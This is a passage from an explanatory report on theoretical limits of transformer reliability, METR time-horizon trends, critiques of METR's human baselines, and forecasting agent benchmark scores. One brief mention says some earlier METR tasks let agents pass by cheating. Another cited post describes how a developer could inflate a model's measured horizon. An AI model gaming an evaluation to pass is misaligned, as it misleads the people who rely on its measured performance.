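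The N² × d bound on computation applies to one pass, which produces one token. Sikka and Sikka's first example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. There are n^k such strings, so a model that writes the whole list makes at least n^k passes, and its total computation grows with the list. The list may still be too long to write in practice. The formula n^k also answers the question of how many strings there are, though Sikka and Sikka consider that task as impossible as listing them.

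The paper's second example, multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns, stays within the bound even for one pass. The usual method takes about n³ operations. But the two matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens, and one pass over it takes at least 4n⁴ × d operations.

The theorem would also need a proof that *every* method takes n³ operations, which the running time of one method does not provide. The usual way to multiply matrices has an exponent of 3, but faster ways have existed since 1969. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Google DeepMind reached an exponent of about 2.37 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. By late November, OpenAI had also proved that arithmetic circuits cannot do better.

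The number of operations a problem takes also doesn't determine whether a transformer can solve it in a single pass. Multiplying matrices takes many operations, but most of them can run in parallel. The cup problem takes only n simple steps, but if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for lists of every length.

The argument about checking has similar problems. Sikka and Sikka consider a salesperson who must visit 20 cities and ask how to verify that a proposed route is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative would mean checking about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. They rule out heuristics and approximations. But an exact method that stores the best partial routes needs only about 400 million basic operations, which an agent's program can finish in minutes at most.

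Checking can also be much easier than solving. To test whether C is the product of n × n matrices A and B, a program can pick a random list x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, each trial detects the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 trials all miss it is less than one in a million.

The theorem mentions agents, but its proof covers only a single call to a model. Sikka and Sikka grant that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each step still does a bounded amount of computation and the number of reasoning tokens is too small. The first reason conflicts with the theorems on written reasoning, which show that a series of bounded steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation. The second reason is sound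 when a task needs an enormous number of steps and no program can shorten it.

Like any computer, an agent limited to a certain number of operations still cannot finish a task that needs more. That number includes the operations in every call to the model and in every program the agent runs.

### Bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other limits depended on an assumption that turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has three variables, some of them negated. With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. A strong form held that, as clauses get longer, no method stays much faster than 2^n.

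In October 2026, OpenAI refuted both. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

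Sikka and Sikka cite a 2023 paper in which Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved that computing attention takes time proportional to the square of the input length, *unless* the strong hypothesis is false. Since the hypothesis has been refuted, the proof no longer rules out a faster method, although the refutation does not supply one. The standard method still takes about N² × d operations. A faster method that computes the same result would reduce the computation a model needs, but it would not change which problems the model can solve.

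| Result | What it relies on | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| One pass stays within TC⁰ | Limits on precision | None |
| One pass cannot solve the cup problem at every length | TC⁰ and NC¹ being different | None |
| Sikka and Sikka's theorem | The time-hierarchy theorem | None |
| Attention needs quadratic time | The strong hypothesis | Loses its support |

The hypotheses also supported estimates of the minimum time any program, including one run by an agent, must take on particular problems, such as finding a large group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Those estimates have lost their support too.

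The refutation has no practical effect yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Proofs that every model must make mistakes

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that every language model gives a wrong answer to some input. The core of the proof is a *diagonal argument*. They number all possible models and all possible prompts, then define the correct answer to each prompt as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

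The argument can also be used to define a task on which every model in the list is wrong infinitely often. If we define the correct answer to prompt j to differ from the answers of the first j models, then the tenth model, for example, is wrong on the tenth prompt and every later one. Better training does not help, because the list can include every model that anyone could train.

However, the proof defines its "correct answers" only to differ from the models' outputs, and nothing connects them to questions that people ask. The same argument applies to any computer program, including a calculator, which still adds correctly because the definition of a sum doesn't depend on what the calculator displays.

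The proof also does not give a frequency of errors, because it does not depend on how often each prompt occurs. A model that failed on every prompt longer than a million words but was otherwise perfect would fail on infinitely many prompts. But if only one in a billion of the prompts people sent were that long, its error rate would be one in a billion. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title and calls for care in drawing practical conclusions from diagonal arguments.

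*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how often errors occur in an abstract setting. An algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings, but it may keep making mistakes forever as long as their rate stays below a given limit. The paper proves that raising this limit lets algorithms handle strictly more collections of languages. For some collections, though, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These are worst-case results, so they do not predict a real model's error rate on ordinary requests.

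### Ceilings that come with a number

Majumdar derives a numerical limit from the information in the prompt. Let X be the prompt and Y the correct output. The *reliability ceiling* is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If eight answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. A prompt that narrows them down to two removes two of those bits, so R* is 2/3. R* is not a success rate, since a model that guesses between the two remaining answers is right half the time.

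Majumdar divides the missing information into two parts. A model could in principle obtain some of it, such as a user's preferences or the contents of a file, and an agent can raise its ceiling, R*, by asking a question or opening the file. The rest has no settled value, as when readers disagree about which poem is best. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, R* is already 1, provided that programs that behave the same way count as the same output. The ceiling therefore allows perfect reliability on much of the work that agents do.

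As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on benchmarks where progress has stalled. In mathematics these scores are nearly perfect, but on most writing benchmarks they are well below the maximum. That fits the theory, although inconsistent grading could also limit the writing scores.

He and colleagues define a different ceiling, the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on a task. In their version of the cup problem, the prompt fully determines the answer, so R* is 1, but without written steps the fixed-depth ceiling for long lists is about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. R* depends on what the model knows, while the fixed-depth ceiling depends on how much sequential work it can do. Neither gives the error rate of an agent that has the information and enough steps.

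Majumdar also gives a minimum chance of failure for an output of L tokens, 1 − e^(−εL), which is close to LeCun's formula. The result as stated assumes an error rate of *at most* ε per token, but a flawless model meets that condition and never fails. The formula requires a rate of *at least* ε, so it depends on an assumption about the model's errors, as LeCun's argument does.

### From a possible solution to a reliable one

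Training may not find a transformer that solves a problem, even when a proof shows that one exists. He and colleagues included a task that a circuit of fixed depth can solve perfectly at every length, but their models without written steps reached only 25% at 128 items. Those models had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest.

Training also failed in one case where the models wrote out only some of their steps. In the version with 60 arrangements, models that wrote every intermediate arrangement were always right, even with 128 instructions, but models that skipped some did no better than chance. If they skipped only a few at a time, lack of depth cannot explain the failure, because four-layer models could follow about 30 instructions in one pass.

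A model that can solve a problem may still do so unreliably. He and colleagues described the same task in words to Qwen3-32B, with every rule in the prompt. When it wrote out its full reasoning, the model was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. The theorems allow a transformer to solve far longer lists by writing its steps, so this failure is weak evidence of a limit on what transformers can compute.

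Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, found a similar gap with a simpler task. They asked more than 100 model variants to count the letters in a row of identical letters, and lengthened the row until the answers became unreliable. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly, often giving a round number such as 500. The failures began at lengths far below the models' context limits. Reasoning variants used several times as many tokens but gained little, and some did worse.

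Dai and Fan found a pattern of activity inside Gemma 3 27B that rose with the count and broke down at 27 items, where the model's answers became wrong. Replacing this activity with activity from a run with a different count changed the model's answer. They conclude that models count by moving through a limited number of internal states, much as a child counts on fingers.

This does not show that transformers cannot count. Threshold gates can count, so the task lies within TC⁰, and a log-precision transformer could in principle do it in one pass. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of bits of precision cannot, in one pass, even tell whether a long enough string contains an odd or even number of 1s. That limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it does not predict a failure at 27.

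An agent can use a program to count letters, but keeping track of which instructions still apply during a long job is harder to hand over. Dai and Fan found that GPT-5.4 mini counted much less accurately while also solving a reasoning or coding problem, and that keeping a second count reduced accuracy less. They suggest that difficult reasoning and simple tracking compete for the same limited capacity.

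## How time horizons have grown from model to model

In March 2025, the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. METR's first estimate, for models released since 2019, was a doubling about every seven months, or roughly threefold growth per year.

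METR has had to change its tasks because newer agents solved most of the old ones. Part of the change in the doubling time comes from the new tasks rather than the models.

### What the new tasks changed

The original 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the description or human time of 53 others. Some old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and some let an agent pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them, plus Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate comes from Cotra.

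| Model | Released | Horizon on 170 tasks | Horizon on 228 tasks | 95% interval on 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 2 h to 8 h |
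| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

Progress looked faster on the larger task set, even though METR was measuring mostly the same models. Estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that calculation reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

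Within weeks, the larger set had few tasks left that the best agents couldn't solve. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in it that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When an agent fails so few tasks, it is hard to tell a 12-hour horizon from a 40-hour one, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours.

Estimates for recent models are also more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

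The 27-hour figure comes from longer, more open-ended tasks than the earlier figures, so comparing them is risky. The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November is little more than one doubling in nine months, which would be a sharp slowdown. But the older task set could not measure 12 hours precisely, and a harder set can lower a model's measured horizon, as the January revision did for GPT-4. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

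### What each doubling requires

Under a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of T has a hazard of

λ = ln(2) / T

Doubling the horizon T therefore means halving the hazard λ. An agent with a one-hour horizon has about a 1.2% risk of failure per minute of human work, and one with a 27-hour horizon has a 0.04% risk. The hazard falls by 70% in a year at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, and by 90% at one doubling every 3.6 months.

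As the time horizon rises from one hour to 27 hours, an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 97% on one-hour tasks and from 0.4% to 81% on eight-hour tasks.

If the hazard falls as a task goes on, doubling the horizon takes less improvement than it would with a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve, the hazard at any given point in a task is proportional to 1/T^κ, where T is the horizon. With κ at 0.6, an agent doubles its horizon by cutting its hazard by a third. Going from one hour to 27 requires a hazard about one-seventh as high, rather than the one twenty-seventh required if the hazard were constant. People who agree on the trend in horizons can therefore still disagree about how much more dependable agents have become at each point in a task.

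Some doublings are also easier than others. Three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Growth in 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how much agents improved, more than growth since then does. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing horizons alongside plots showing whether human time still predicts difficulty for AI.

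### Exponential, or faster?

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 17 months. In the second forecast, the doubling times (3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + …) add up to 36 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then, which would mean an agent with no risk of failure.

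METR tested how well several curves fit the time horizons of models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also sees no reason to fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

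Doubling times have become shorter since then, though not steadily. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's larger task set later gave 89 days for models released since 2024. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These numbers cover different tasks and periods, but they fit a single speed-up around 2024 at least as well as continuous acceleration.

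*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the 228-task results. All four match the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly, so the measurements alone may not be enough to tell which is right.

The forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that measuring horizons at a fixed success rate probably understates progress, and compares agents with people instead, since people also fail at long tasks. Hamilton's Weibull shapes, 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, show why the task length at which the two are equally reliable can grow so fast. The two success curves cross at a length proportional to T^(0.6/0.23), where T is the agent's 50% horizon, so each doubling of T multiplies that length by about six. If the agent's curve became as flat as the human one, the crossing point would go to infinity. This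 is how an estimate can reach 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

Such a number is only a rough guide, and it depends on METR's human success rates, which are artificially low. The author agrees that METR needs better human data, but calculates that a stronger human baseline would only move the date of human-level performance from early to late 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

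The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. One of its curves had the horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best, and another forum user called this strong evidence against the curve. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 still had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. However, the 80% horizon is a somewhat unfair test. METR fits a single two-parameter curve, so improving on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.

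Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the research that produces new AI. METR looked for this acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The comparison uses a capability index, not time horizons. Outsiders cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

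### How far errors in the human times matter

METR treats the human time for each task as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler let those times vary, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

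An error that multiplies every human time by the same number does not change the doubling time, because it moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. METR has defended its work in the same way, arguing that the trend would hold even if every measurement were off by a factor of ten. An error that large would equal about two years of progress at the original rate and one year at the current rate.

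The 10% figure assumes that the tasks stay the same. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 20%.

The defence also fails if the error grows with task length, which is Witkin's most serious point in *Against the METR graph*. When METR compared outside contractors with the engineers who maintained a piece of software, the maintainers fixed its problems 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin suspects that expertise saves more time on long tasks than on very short ones. Suppose experts take as long as METR's contractors on a one-hour task but only a quarter as long on a 16-hour task. A measured rise from 1 hour to 16 would then be a rise from 1 hour to 4 in expert time. The horizon would have doubled twice instead of four times, so the true doubling time would be twice the published one.

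Other errors would instead make growth look slower than it is. METR watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as a sign that the human times are inflated, but subtracting that time would shorten the short tasks most and make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility, which only METR has the data to check, that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and METR has underestimated the growth.

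Witkin also objects to the sample of human times. The largest group of tasks had about three successful times per task. METR found most of the people through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. Witkin argues that the published intervals leave out all uncertainty about human times and would be enormous if they included it. ErnestScribbler's result supports the first claim, but including that uncertainty widened the intervals for horizons by only 14%. Chance variation in a small sample therefore seems to matter much less than a bias that all the human times share.

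Some agents may have seen the answers, because 11 of the 35 task families that Witkin could identify in the largest group had public solutions. Another 10 had public task descriptions. The tasks were also unevenly spread across lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours long, none of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved. It suggests that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on computer-security contests, which make up most of the six.

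METR concedes much of this. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work and that its horizons compare models with a newcomer. It did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. In its published defence, METR answers the objection that its human times are uniformly too high, but not the objection that the error varies with task length.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applies the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, using results from 2025 or earlier. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a typical slope for the success curve and worked out which horizon would produce that score.

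| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Contest mathematics, science questions and competitive programming | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | about as fast |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

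Time horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster in every field, but their lengths differed greatly. On websites and desktop programs, agents were about two years behind. One test's developers traced 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a short horizon can come from one weak skill.

In some fields, a time horizon is not a useful measure. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, since the question usually stays the same length. If so, the chance of error would not compound as videos get longer. In a test made from freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether o1 would succeed at it.

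Witkin does not accept the other fields as independent support. In a comment on the website of Transformer, which published the article, Witkin points out that many of the human times are guesses, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models for all of these tests. Some of the guesses are rough. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed his own attempts. For a school competition, he spread the exam's three hours over its 15 questions by assuming that the longest took five times as long as the shortest. METR adds that benchmarks nearly always take little effort to score, which makes it easy to train models on similar tasks.

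### Tasks that need judgment

Most of METR's tasks are scored automatically, unlike most jobs. Witkin notes that on the messier half of the original tasks, no model in METR's 2025 results succeeded more than 30% of the time.

In November 2026, METR reported on tasks that have no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then graded. The researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

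Models are still improving at such work. METR rated the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own researchers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of task to remain hard to establish. An expert's grade does not convert into hours of human work, and two experts may grade the same work differently.

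Other tests on real work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam calculated that 80% horizons estimated from a capability index were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's.

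The gap also appears in the strongest models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research and development, though it was not certain.

When feedback on a task is slow or missing, developers have no reliable score to use in reinforcement learning, so the model gets less practice at that work. The agent also has no failed test to alert it to a mistake, so it is less likely to recover. In research, for example, it may take months to discover that a direction is worthless.

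### What drove the growth

A new model usually differs from the last one in size, training data, reinforcement learning and how much reasoning it writes, and METR may also run it in a different scaffold. The trend in time horizons reflects the combined effect of these changes.

The pattern across fields suggests that reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI capability and found a speed-up on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools and is less like the tasks used in recent reinforcement learning. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest speed-up.

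By the time of GPT-5, developers were using much more reinforcement learning and had trained several models with far more computing power than GPT-4. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but it came in small steps. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that more reinforcement learning could push the horizon to eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

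The evidence on written reasoning is clearer, because Sinha and colleagues eliminated self-conditioning in the running-sum task just by turning reasoning on. But nobody has separated the causes of growth in METR's time horizons in the same way.

Better recovery from mistakes also seems to have contributed. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that an agent built on a GPT-4 model from late 2023 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a year later.

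Better recovery from errors can also explain a faster trend, even if no single ability is improving faster. Over a long task, the hazard is roughly the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the agent never repairs. If each of these halves every 7.2 months, their product halves every 3.6 months. Pass and fail results would look the same if agents never repaired errors and their error rate halved every 3.6 months.

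The scaffold has played a smaller part, at least in METR's own measurements. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and then runs it six times on each real task. The choices include simple loops and developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex. In January 2026, METR also moved from Vivaria, its in-house testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five models on the original tasks with both:

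| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

The switch changed a model's horizon by about a third at most, and only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly differently between the two systems. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than thirtyfold with either system. But both systems provide a general-purpose loop with similar tools, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of a scaffold designed for one kind of task.

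Token budgets also affect measured time horizons, because an agent that runs out of tokens fails regardless of its ability. In the original study, METR gave models enough computing power that adding more no longer raised their scores, and it still checks after each evaluation whether the budget was sufficient. The public leaderboards used for several of the other fields have no such rule and mix results from different scaffolds and budgets, so part of the growth they show may come from developers using larger budgets for each attempt.

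## Predicting agent results from a model's general ability

Long agent tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters try to predict an agent's results from facts that are easier to get. They usually estimate a model's general ability from its release date or the computing power used to train it, then convert that estimate into the share of an agent benchmark's tasks the model should solve.

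### From ability to a success rate

The second stage needs a *link function*, a curve that turns an ability score with no upper limit into a success rate between 0 and 100%. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and the parameter a determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves half the tasks. METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon as C and the logarithm of the task's length as D.

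Because the curve is S-shaped, the same gain in ability can change one benchmark score a lot and another hardly at all. The table shows a model whose ability rises from 150 to 160, with *a* = 0.1.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Success at 150 | Success at 160 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Middling | 155 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| Hard | 190 | 2% | 5% | 3 |

The odds of success (successes per failure) grow by a factor of 2.7 in every row, so a 3-point gain on the hard benchmark reflects as much progress as a 24-point gain on the medium-difficulty one.

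Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the computer game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at the base difficulty at all. How fast models seem to be improving therefore depends heavily on which difficulty setting one follows.

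### Where the ability score comes from

Researchers traditionally studied how performance grows with computing power by training models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 publicly available models. They assumed that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities.

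Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one number captures most of the differences between their scores. This number, called the first *principal component*, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models. It accounts for about 80% of the variation.

Ruan and colleagues found that they could accurately predict the agent results of models such as GPT-4 from simpler, non-agent benchmarks. To test whether the method could extrapolate, they fitted their curves only to the lower scores and predicted the higher ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this worked better than predicting from computing power or the number of parameters. But the 2024 results predate reasoning models, so they cannot show whether the same curves hold when developers change how they train models.

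### A forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict agents' benchmark scores. Each method started from either release date or computing power. It then predicted the score directly or first estimated one of two measures of ability, the first principal component or the model's *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena. On that website, people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and a model's rating depends on which models it beats and which it loses to, as in chess.

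They tested the methods on 38 existing models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of their time, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
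|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date was a surprisingly good predictor, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. But the test covered few leading models, and some of its prediction periods lasted only two months. It also used benchmarks of questions and instructions, such as school mathematics and graduate-level science, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works for agents.

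Pimpale and colleagues then applied the method based on Elo ratings to agents, because the ratings were public for almost every leading model. They made separate forecasts for two levels of *elicitation*, the effort put into getting a model to perform at its best. For the lower level, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For the higher level, they added the best published results, many from scaffolds that other developers had tuned to the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

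| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | 90% with high elicitation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was a score of 0.73 in January 2026, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The expected date for agents to reach 1 was around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

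When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the higher forecast of 87% for January. The same shortfall in ability would be about 11 points in the middle of the S-curve, rather than six, because scores change more slowly near the top. The lower forecast is harder to judge because it applied to a particular simple scaffold with a limit of 50 messages.

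Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models without extensive reasoning. On this benchmark, reasoning models did not raise the best score above the high forecast.

### Sudden jumps from steady gains

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, as in LeCun's formula. Raising the accuracy per step from 95% to 99% then raises the chance of finishing from about 8% to about 61%.

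| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps, out of 50 | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

The same effect is central to a debate about *emergent abilities*, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Pimpale and colleagues recount that Srivastava and colleagues noticed sudden jumps in 2022 on some tasks in a large collection of tests, and that Wei and colleagues examined them further that year. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps depend heavily on the scoring method. In the table, a score that credits each correct step rises gradually while the chance of finishing rises sharply. Ruan and colleagues also found that several apparently emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves and could be predicted from small models' results.

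Even when the underlying curve is smooth, the move from 8% to 61% changes what the agent is good for, because someone who needs a finished task gets no benefit from 47 correct steps. A jump may also come from the model rather than the scoring, if the model learns one decisive step that it used to get wrong, like the difficult moves in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles.

A forecaster can also go wrong by assuming that the chance of finishing a long task follows a logistic curve as ability rises. Suppose that accuracy per step does follow such a curve, and that the forecaster has seen models with 90% and 95% accuracy per step finish the 50-step task 0.5% and 8% of the time. A logistic curve through those two results predicts that a model with 99% accuracy per step will finish 97% of the time, but the true figure is 61%. The prediction is too high because a logistic curve is symmetrical, while the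 chance of finishing climbs steeply from very low levels and more slowly near the top.

Such errors may partly cancel when a benchmark combines many tasks. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, who could predict models' combined score on a large set of tasks from computing power, but not their scores on individual tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates it by fitting the logistic curve to the scores of many models on many benchmarks, which gives estimates of each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Two models' ECI scores can therefore be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks.

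The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index began and scores 150 now, only because Epoch changed the scale (Lewis 2026, *General capability*).

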